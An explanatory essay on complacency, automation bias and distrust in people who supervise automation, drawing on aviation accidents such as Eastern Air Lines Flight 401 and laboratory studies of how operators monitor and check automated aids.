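# Complacency, automation bias and distrust: why reducing one failure does not simply mean accepting more of the other

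## What complacency, automation bias and distrust are

When automation takes over people's work, someone usually still has to supervise it. A pilot watches the autopilot, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, and a programmer approves code that an AI agent wrote. People supervising automation can accept wrong output, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject correct output, which they call under-reliance. A driver who follows her navigation device into a one-way street, past a no-entry sign she could have read, is over-relying on it. Under-reliance can follow from an earlier error, as when a driver ignores a correct detour round a closed bridge because his device misled him last month, and spends an hour in the queue.

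Both drivers have counterparts in industry. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people do or do not rely on machines, cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The review also cites Shoshana Zuboff's study of paper mills, where some operators rejected the new automated controllers and so lost part of their potential benefit. The study helps explain the operators' unease. One process operator told Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and that he felt uncomfortable away from those signs.

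### Complacency

The word "complacency" came into this field from aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA programme to which pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents, has defined it since 1976. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports the definition as self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful because they have made an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a mistaken belief (that all is well) and a lapse in watching, and only the lapse leaves much evidence.

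Later definitions moved towards things that researchers can measure. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, compared these definitions and found three common features: a person is responsible for monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often or less carefully than some standard requires, and performance observably suffers, typically because the person misses a fault or notices it late. Complacency in this sense means harming performance by checking an automated system less than its risks warrant. Whether it causes the accidents that investigators blame on it is disputed.

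Judging whether an operator is complacent requires a standard for how often she should check the system. Suppose she looks at a gauge every ten minutes. If faults arise at random moments, she will discover one after five minutes on average, and sometimes after nearly ten. That may be soon enough for a slow leak but far too late for a fire. Checking also takes time that she could spend on other work, so the right rate depends on how often the system fails, how fast a failure does damage and what else she has to do. Lee and See report Neville Moray's argument that an operator who weighs the time spent looking against the probability of a failure may be monitoring optimally and will still miss a fault now and then. A missed fault is therefore not enough to establish complacency without evidence that she checked less often than she should have.

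### Automation bias

Complacency concerns how people watch an automated system, while automation bias concerns how they make decisions with one. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias in 1996 as, essentially, using an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. People take this shortcut because it is usually a good one.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not point it out. For example, someone types "form" for "from", sees no red underline from the spell-checker and sends the letter. In a commission error, a person follows wrong automated advice although contrary evidence was available. For example, someone types an unusual surname correctly but accepts the spell-checker's replacement, even though a business card with the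 right name is beside the keyboard. Without the card or any other evidence to check, the advice would still have been wrong, but accepting it would not have been a commission error because the writer would not have neglected anything.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors. An operator who misses an engine fault because no warning light came on has monitored too little, and has also relied on the absence of a warning instead of checking the engine readings. Researchers long treated the two as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both, and that experts as well as novices show them. The distinction remains useful because someone can make a commission error while watching the aid very closely and neglecting everything else.

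### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the two broader failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Complacency and automation bias are both forms of misuse, while the driver in the queue at the bridge is an example of disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summarised the research of the time as showing that operators often both misuse and disuse automation.

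Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers automate a function, or managers install the automation, without enough regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The term is less widely used than those two, but it is a useful reminder that the operator's attitude is only one possible cause of either.

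### Trust, reliance and attention

"She trusted the machine" can describe what she believed, what she did, or where she was looking. Much of the argument about complacency depends on distinguishing these three.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Here, distrust means believing that a system is less dependable than it is. A driver who doubts a navigation device that really is bad does not distrust it in this sense, because his doubt is accurate. Liu, Fuld and Wickens found distrust of this kind in an experiment that Lee and See recount. The researchers based an automated system's performance on the participants' own behaviour, so that person and machine performed at exactly the same level. The participants still had more confidence in themselves.

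Reliance is behaviour, namely whether a person uses the output. Lee and See connect it with trust through a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors also affect each step. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to set it up. Self-confidence also affects reliance. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar one, presumably because they had a better alternative in their own knowledge of the city.

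A pilot can disobey a warning without distrusting it, as a pilot's report that NASA published in 1976 shows. The aircraft's flaps stuck on the approach to San Francisco, and the pilot deliberately steepened the descent for a stretch so that he could bring the engines up to power early. The sink rate set off the ground proximity warning, a loud command to pull up. The operating rule was to obey it every time, but he did not, and landed safely. He knew about the sink rate and had chosen it. He complained that the same command was used for several different conditions, so pilots had to guess which one applied. Elsewhere in the report he describes real doubt about the system. He had flown for months with a modified version that worked normally the vast majority of the time, and remarked that it "only takes a few malfunctions" to make a pilot question its reliability. Disobeying a warning can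 thus come from distrust, from confusion about its meaning, or from knowing something that the sensors do not register.

Reliance also doesn't always change when one would expect it to. Victor Riley, who co-wrote the misuse and disuse paper, gave students a simple computer task in which they had to decide whether a character was a letter or a number while keeping a marker on target. They could leave the letter-or-number decision to an automated aid, which was right either 50% or 90% of the time. According to Gawron, only 35% of them used the aid under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and the share did not drop after the aid failed. When Riley repeated the exercise with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. Because these figures measure only use, they don't show whether the pilots still believed in the aid, had not noticed the failure,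 or were too busy to switch.

Attention, meaning what a person looks at and takes in, is distinct from both trust and reliance. Two drivers may follow the same instruction to turn left, one after reading the road sign and the other without looking at it. They rely on the instruction equally, and if it is right they get the same result, but only the driver who read the sign would have caught a mistake. A lapse of attention also need not come from trust, since a pilot can be distracted whatever they think of the autopilot. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley analysed 143 incidents from the NASA reporting system and found that failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason for it was that another task had distracted the pilot.

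This gap also appears in attempts to measure complacency as an attitude. Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman built a questionnaire to measure a person's potential for complacency. It asked people how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as that people save time by using cash machines rather than a bank teller. Studies disagree on whether high scorers miss more faults. In a 2001 NASA study by Lawrence Prinzel and colleagues, 40 students watched an automated system while doing two manual tasks, and high scorers monitored it worse. But Singh and his co-authors had earlier found that, with automation of constant reliability, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See suggest as a possible explanation that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but they say this needs further study.

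The result that came out as expected also calls for caution. In Prinzel's study, the complacency score correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday slips, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with one on proneness to boredom. High scorers may have missed faults because they miss things in general. Either way, a favourable opinion of automation is poor evidence that someone has stopped checking it.

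### The one-scale view of trust

Much of the field has been organised around the idea that trust should match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, a notion they trace in part to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987. They draw it as a graph with the automation's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above it and leads to misuse, while distrust lies below it and leads to disuse. If T is a person's trust and c is the capability that would justify it, both on the same scale, then T − c is positive for overtrust and negative for distrust. It cannot be both, so a person cannot be at risk of both failures with a given system at a given moment.

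The view has real support. People do tend to use automation they trust and to reject automation they do not. Trust also responds to evidence: it falls after a fault and recovers gradually if the fault was a passing one. John Lee and Neville Moray modelled this in simulated process control with a first-order differential equation. The simplest equation of that type is

dT/dt = (c − T)/τ

where the time constant τ sets how quickly trust catches up with capability. Most of the adjustment comes early and the rest trails off exponentially. With a large τ, people go on trusting a system for some time after it has deteriorated, and go on doubting it for some time after someone has repaired it. Lee and Moray's own time-series model, which was richer than this, accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' patterns of reliance.

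An equation like this assumes that people keep seeing how the system performs, but often they do not. Someone who distrusts an automatic controller switches it off and learns nothing more that could change their mind. Someone who trusts it highly may monitor it less, as Muir and Moray found, so they may miss the occasional fault that would have lowered their trust. Small initial differences can then grow, so that an operator who starts slightly above the line drifts towards full automation while a slightly more sceptical colleague ends up doing everything by hand.

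Lee and See argue that trust needs resolution and specificity as well as the right overall level. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it follows the particular function, mode or moment. Suppose a navigation device is excellent on motorways and unreliable on new housing estates. A driver who trusts it moderately everywhere will doubt it on the motorway and believe it on the estate, and raising or lowering that trust only reduces one error by increasing the other. A driver who knows where the maps are out of date can avoid both. On Lee and See's account, good calibration combined with high resolution and specificity reduces both misuse and disuse.

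In its plain form, though, the view is that complacent people fail to check because they trust the system too much, so lowering their trust should improve their monitoring. If an operator learns that the system fails more often than she supposed, she should look at the raw readings more often and catch more of its faults. Until her trust falls to match the system's capability, the only downside is the extra effort of looking. If it falls further, she should start to reject correct output.

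## Aviation: complacency in accident reports and pilots who followed a false fire warning

### How complacency became a named cause

Aviation used complacency as an explanation well before anyone had measured it. Analysts coded incident reports using NASA's 1976 definition, and could assign complacency to an event much as they might assign bad weather. But while weather can be checked against separate records, analysts had to infer complacency from a written account, usually the pilot's own, by judging what the pilot had taken for granted and how well he had been watching.

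In 1981, the psychologist Earl Wiener reported that more than half of 100 highly experienced airline captains in a survey named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. Wiener was less sure, and titled his paper "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" He described complacency as a "low index of suspicion", but thought such descriptions were too vague to help much until someone did experiments. The captains' answers are good evidence of what they believed, but few of them can have known what the crews in those accidents had been looking at.

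*Complacency*, a review of the term by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes an early definition, citing Wiener's paper, in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. Under this definition, complacent crews hurry through checklists and watch their instruments less closely. A safety manager can do very little with this, because nearly every airline crew has these supposed causes and nearly any lapse would count as an effect of complacency.

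Later definitions still failed to separate what pilots think of automation from how well they monitor it. In an article on a survey of one airline's pilots, the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) treated "automation complacency" as interchangeable with "automation overconfidence", and defined both as no longer applying the appropriate supervision and monitoring. Giving both terms this definition makes it impossible to ask whether overconfidence causes lapses in monitoring.

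### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

One of the accidents that writers on complacency cite most often happened near Miami on 29 December 1972. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board was coming in to land when the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked failed to come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades, on a clear night with no moon, to sort out the problem.

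At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the light's lens assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer down into the electronics bay to check the wheel by eye. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help. For more than two minutes the captain and first officer discussed how the lens might have gone in wrong.

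At 23:40:38, during that conversation, a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit to signal that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody remarked on it, and the flight recorder shows no correction. About a minute later the crew told the controller that they would like to come back, and began to turn. At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude," and then asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds after his first remark. The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later of their injuries.

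The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of flight and to detect the descent in time. It attributed that failure to their preoccupation with the landing-gear light. The word "complacency" does not appear in this finding. The NTSB recorded that, in the wreckage, both autopilot switches were off and the altitude window still showed 2,000 feet. The window displayed the altitude the crew had selected, so they needed to check an altimeter to learn their actual altitude.

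The crew clearly checked too little, since an aircraft at 2,000 feet has only minutes to spare if it begins to sink. The reason is much harder to establish. They may have stopped looking because they trusted the autopilot to hold the altitude, and if so, a little suspicion would have helped. Or the jammed light may have absorbed their attention, as other tasks distracted pilots in so many of the incidents that Jones and Endsley analysed. Both explanations are probably partly true, because people can let themselves become engrossed in a task only when something else is flying the aircraft.

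The controller's part in the accident receives less attention. He also had an automated system, a radar display that printed each aircraft's altitude beside its symbol, and just before the crew asked to come back he saw a reading of 900 feet. He asked, "how are things comin' along out there?", but he testified that he called because the flight was nearing the edge of his airspace, and that he had no doubt about its safety. He said that brief errors in the displayed altitude were common, and that he would have needed more than one sweep of the radar to confirm a real deviation. So 32 seconds before impact, the crew were relying on an autopilot that was not holding their altitude, while the controller discounted a correct reading. His caution was reasonable, since the display often showed brief errors. But making everyone more suspicious of automation that night would have made his error more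 likely.

### The folk-model dispute

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency, used as a cause, is a folk model, meaning an everyday explanation that has passed into technical use without becoming more precise. A scientific explanation should break a phenomenon into observable parts, but writers on complacency tend to replace the word with another of the same kind. Aerossurance lists boredom, over-reliance, overconfidence, contentment and trust among the terms people have used to define it, and none of these is easier to see in a cockpit recording than complacency itself.

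The explanation also tends to be circular, since the missed descent is both what complacency is meant to explain and the evidence that the crew were complacent. Dekker and Hollnagel objected that no accident could count against a claim of this form. Such a claim is also easy to extend to cases nobody has studied, because it fits them all equally well. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety library, says that use of the term is still disputed, and reports critics' view that it gives an illusion of understanding what causes risks.

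Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had by then tied complacency to measurements other than the accident itself. An experimenter can give two groups the same task and the same fault, provide automation to only one, and compare how often each group misses the fault. She can also record how often people look at the raw information. The theory is not circular, because these experiments could show that people with automation check the raw information and catch the fault just as often as people without automation.

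The reply succeeds for experiments but is much weaker for accident reports. The L-1011's recorder was unusually capable for its day, and investigators printed out 62 measurements from it, including engine thrust and the position of the controls, but none of them shows where a pilot was looking. An investigator who writes "complacency" is therefore usually inferring it from the outcome, which is the practice Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. "Nobody looked at the altimeter for several minutes" is a better finding because someone could dispute it with evidence.

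The label "complacency" can also hide a fault in the equipment. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the control unit was in a different mode, in which "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into a mountain several miles short of the airport. A pilot could have glanced at that setting repeatedly and seen what he expected each time, unless he also checked the mode. The crash could be described as a failure to monitor, but telling crews to be less complacent would not have made the two settings easier to tell apart.

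### The false fire warning

Simulator studies can come closer than accidents to showing what a pilot was relying on, because the experimenter decides which signs are present. *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reported a study in which professional pilots flew simulated flights on which some of the automation failed. The pilots were used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. Sometimes the automation failed silently, for example by not loading a new altitude, although the displays gave the pilots enough information to notice. They made omission errors on up to 55% of these silent failures.

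The researchers also showed the pilots a false engine-fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. When they later explained the decision, 67% recalled at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

The pilots' actions also contradicted what they said they would do. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would accompany a real engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, yet wrote that the fire message alone would not justify doing so. They already knew the rule about cross-checking and agreed with it, so they would have learned nothing from a reminder.

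Most of the pilots described having more evidence of a fire than they had. A cautious pilot might reasonably act even on a doubtful warning, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down whereas an engine fire can destroy it, but these pilots did not give that reason. The phrase "a low index of suspicion" does not describe them very well either. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine has suspected the engine when he should have suspected the warning, and general advice to be more suspicious would not help him decide which to doubt.

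Mosier calls the false recollections "phantom memory". She suggests that experience can mislead pilots by making them see what they expect. An expert knows that fires come with abnormal temperatures and other warnings, so a fire message brings those to mind too. If two thirds of pilots can sincerely remember checks that would have been impossible, a pilot's own account, including those in the incident reports that NASA's analysts coded, is weak evidence that he looked at anything.

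The pilots were capable of cross-checking. Mosier describes a later experiment in which she and her colleagues gave pilots conflicting information. The pilots generally took longer, looked at more indicators and double-checked more of them. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. In the fire study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation also checked more than the others. An engine-fire message combines a familiar pattern with an apparent need to hurry, so it is close to the worst case for cross-checking.

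An earlier simulation by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani (1992) compared how crews with different amounts of automation handled ambiguous signs of an engine fire. According to Aviation Today, 75% of crews with an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. Crews with more automated checklists also discussed fewer pieces of information before deciding. This comparison is more informative than the error rate alone in the false-fire study, because it shows that most crews with paper checklists avoided the error.

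### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka made the comparison more exactly, though with students instead of pilots. The first experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, had 80 participants. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up, pressed a button whenever a symbol on a map passed a waypoint, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

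The aid gave no alert on six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while those without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced identical events, so the difference arose because having the aid made people watch less well, not because of a general tendency to miss things. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and participants followed 3.92 of these on average.

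Participants with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Removing the aid would have nearly eliminated the omissions on those six events but lowered the total score. The choice of whether to provide the aid therefore involved a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Participants did not face that trade-off on individual events, because they could check the gauge, follow the aid's correct instructions and reject its incorrect ones.

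Of the results, the participants' estimates of the aid's reliability fit least well with the idea that complacency comes from excessive trust. The aid announced 94% of events, but participants afterwards estimated about 81% on average. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by almost as much. So on average they distrusted the aid, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions.

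Trust was still related to commission errors, however. People who thought more of the instructions had been wrong made fewer of these errors, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's summary at one point describes the opposite relationship, but her table and main account agree on this direction.) Suspicion may have made these people check, or checking may have revealed more mistakes and made them suspicious. The questions came after the task, so we can't tell which from the correlation. Commission errors correlated more strongly, at 0.66, with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. People may well hand a task over to an aid they think is mediocre if they have another task to do.

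### Wrong advice about icing

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when pilots need help and have little time to check it. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can each cause an aircraft to stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make matters worse. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do.

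When the information was right, pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without one. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid at all. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability r, improves the outcome by g when it is right and worsens it by l when it is wrong, it helps on average only if

r × g > (1 − r) × l

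If an aid does twice as much harm when wrong as good when right, it must be right more than two thirds of the time to do more good than harm. This assumes that pilots follow good and bad advice alike. If they could recognise some of the bad advice, the harm from bad advice (l) would shrink, while the benefit from good advice (g) would stay the same.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm on command displays, which tell pilots what to do. This seemed to favour status displays, which describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the pilot. The reason may be that a pilot who has to decide how to respond to "ice on the tail" still has to think, and might notice an error. However, Parasuraman and Manzey report that a follow-up study did not reproduce the difference between the displays. The evidence that wrong advice does harm is therefore stronger than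 the evidence that a status display reduces that harm.

### Second pilots, briefings and prompts

Airlines have traditionally relied on a second crew member to monitor the first. According to a director of flight operations quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (1992), his or her airline thought the safest arrangement was a senior pilot in the right-hand seat supervising a younger one at the controls. The younger pilot would supply quick reflexes and the older one judgement, and complacency would be less likely to develop. Flight 401 is a counterexample, since it crashed with three crew members and a maintenance specialist in or just below the cockpit, but one accident cannot show how often the arrangement works.

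In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of task, with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and individuals in omission or commission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss roughly 0.6 of the six events.

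Skitka gave the second person 75 multiplication problems to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so the result applies to a busy colleague and may not hold for one whose only task is to monitor. Sharing a task can also reduce each person's effort. In an earlier experiment that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it did not test pilots flying alone for comparison.

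In the same experiment, Skitka told some participants that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. She told a third group that they must check, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
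|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told that they must check, with the two errors explained | 2.59 |

The "Verify" prompt made no difference, and the order to check had no reliable effect on its own. Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third but left omissions unchanged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusion in the journal version of the experiment. Even the best-briefed group followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, though the correct information was on the same screen.

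The briefing may have helped only with commission errors because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to check, whereas when the aid gives no instruction, they have to keep looking without a cue. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Verify" prompt appeared exactly when people needed to check and had no effect. Perhaps people soon stop noticing a word that accompanies every instruction, good or bad. Skitka's report also leaves open whether the briefed participants rejected more of the correct instructions. If they did, the briefing may only have made them more reluctant to follow the aid; if not, it improved their ability to tell good instructions from bad.

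Guidance for airlines has moved towards specifying who should watch what. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, a later summary of Flight 401 by the FAA, the American regulator, lists an improper division of duties while the crew dealt with the light among the causes, along with the failure to monitor. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) treats monitoring as a task that needs written procedures and pilot training. This is more specific than a warning against complacency, and it fits the experimental results better. A second person who is working on the same faulty light, or on an experiment's 75 multiplication problems, adds little protection, so the procedure has to keep someone free to watch the altitude.

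## Laboratory tests of how people monitor and check automation

Because accident records rarely show how closely a crew watched its instruments, researchers have tried to measure complacency in the laboratory.

An early experiment found little complacency. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a simulated air traffic control task from 1989 in which an aid advised people on how to resolve possible collisions. The aid failed once early and once late in a two-hour session. If reliable help had made people complacent, they should have reacted worst to the late failure, but they reacted to it faster than to the early one. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that the session was too short and that the participants had too little else to do. The pilots in NASA's incident reports on complacency had usually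 been handling several tasks at once.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants manually kept a moving marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel. They also had to monitor the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automated routine did most of this, but participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. Each person did four 30-minute sessions.

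The researchers varied the share of malfunctions that the routine caught. Prinzel gives the two levels as 56.25% and 87.5%, or 9 and 14 of every 16 malfunctions. The routine stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were doing much worse than people whose routine varied in reliability. They detected 33% of the routine's failures on average, compared with 82% for the other group, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the routine's reliability changed.

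So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them only when they had other work to do. But the other work can't fully explain the misses, because people with the changing routine had just as much to do and still caught most of the failures.

Prinzel reports no significant difference in detection between people who started with the worse of the two unchanging routines and people who started with the better one. This is the hardest result to explain by trust, because the worse routine missed seven of 16 malfunctions and the better one missed two. Anyone who noticed that a routine was missing nearly half of the malfunctions should have trusted it very little and watched the gauges closely. Average reliability also cannot explain why the changing routine kept people alert, since its average lay between the other two.

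Prinzel suggests an explanation based on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form an impression of something when they have no particular reason to think about it, and do not reconsider that impression while they keep encountering the thing in the same way. A routine that changes every ten minutes may prompt them to reconsider. This is plausible, but detection rates alone cannot confirm it because they do not measure people's impressions.

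### Rarer failures and closer displays

Parasuraman and Manzey describe a follow-up to the 1993 work in which the automation failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do still monitored it poorly. This suggests that the 1993 results are not limited to very poor automation, such as a monitoring system that misses one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept.

Another possibility was that participants had neglected the gauges because they were off to one side. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen. Prinzel reports that people still monitored badly when the routine was right a constant 87.5% of the time, but monitored well when its reliability varied. Other researchers laid the automated display over the tracking task, so that participants could hardly look at one without looking at the other. This did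 not fix the poor monitoring either, so people can evidently look at a display without attending to it.

Researchers also lowered the automation's reliability enough that people should have started monitoring it properly again. Parasuraman and Manzey report that detection was still worse than among people who monitored manually. This counts against the idea that suspicion cures complacency, because these participants had good reason to be suspicious. Giving a task to a machine seems to shift some of people's attention to the tasks they still do themselves. Skitka's student volunteers followed more wrong instructions if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility, which also fits this explanation.

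Parasuraman and Manzey found only weak and mixed correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how closely they monitored it. If trust controlled monitoring, the people who trusted the automation most should have monitored it least. But the weak correlations don't prove that trust is irrelevant, because they may partly reflect when trust was measured. If a participant rates her trust after the session, her answer combines what she believed while monitoring with what she has since learned from the failures.

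In his own experiment, Prinzel examined self-efficacy, here meaning people's confidence in their ability to monitor. He found that high self-efficacy reduced the potential for complacency, but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload and increased other "hazardous states of awareness", such as daydreaming and becoming too absorbed in one task. Confident people may keep more of the work for themselves and then have less attention to spare.

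### When it is reasonable not to look

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that detection rates do not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it can be rational to check a reliable system rarely. To call an operator complacent, a researcher must work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the operator looked less often.

A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each check costs c, faults arise at an average rate of λ per minute, and an undetected fault does damage worth d per minute. Someone who checks every T minutes will find a fault after T/2 minutes on average. If faults are rare compared with checks, her average cost per minute is about

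c/T + λdT/2

and she can minimise it by choosing

T = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose a monitor loses 1 unit for each check and 2 units for each minute a fault goes unnoticed, and faults arise every 100 minutes on average. The best interval between checks is ten minutes. If the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval becomes 100 minutes, and an ideal monitor takes 50 minutes on average to find a fault instead of five. Someone who judged her by this delay would think she had become complacent, but she has only adjusted to a more reliable system.

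The 1993 participants do not look like ideal monitors of this kind. The worse unchanging routine missed 3.5 times as many malfunctions as the better one, so by this formula people using it should have looked at the gauges nearly twice as often and caught a larger share of the failures. But the objection still has force, because detection rates do not measure how much a missed malfunction or a lapse in tracking matters. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether 33% was too low, or by how much.

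### Counting the readings people open

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, three researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology, proposed a standard for judging how people check an aid's advice. This is easier to judge than how often people should glance at a gauge. If an aid reports that a valve is leaking, a researcher can list in advance the readings that would confirm or contradict the report, then count how many of them an operator opens before accepting the diagnosis.

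The participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, which kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on and an aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could send a repair order at once, or first inspect tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The screen hid each reading until they clicked on it and hid it again after ten seconds, so the computer's log recorded every reading they opened. Meanwhile, they had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

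The researchers scored each person by dividing the number of relevant readings opened by the number available, so scores could range from 0 (no check) to 1 (a full check).

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used this score with 23 engineering students after warning them that the aid could fail. The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, and the students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings for those faults. The aid misdiagnosed the last of the 14 faults, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it.

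The researchers measured how thoroughly people checked the aid while it was still right, instead of inferring poor checking from a later error. This measure was related to who later followed the aid when it was wrong. The finding largely answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that attributing an error to complacency only renames it.

### Looking without seeing

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, investigated such cases more closely. Their first experiment had 56 engineering students, 14 of whom worked without an aid. The other 42 each used one of three aids with different degrees of automation. The simplest only gave a diagnosis, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out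 the repair once the student confirmed it.

When the aids were right, students using them chose the correct repair almost every time, compared with an average of 91% for students working alone. The aids gave 18 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially difficult to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly. How much the aid automated made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis.

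Eleven of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings, which plainly contradicted the aid. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed that something did not fit, whereas those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that many of the students who accepted it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

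These students might also have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway. To find out, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had just looked at. Eleven students had followed the aid, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, only one could correctly report the evidence against the aid, and he could give no clear reason for ignoring it. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although it had been much lower. The last could not recall how two of the readings compared.

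The three false memories resemble those of the pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown. They also leave some doubt about when the mistake happened, because a student might have read the low flow correctly and then remembered it as normal after accepting the diagnosis. The reading times in the first experiment make inattention the more likely explanation, but this part of the evidence comes from only five people.

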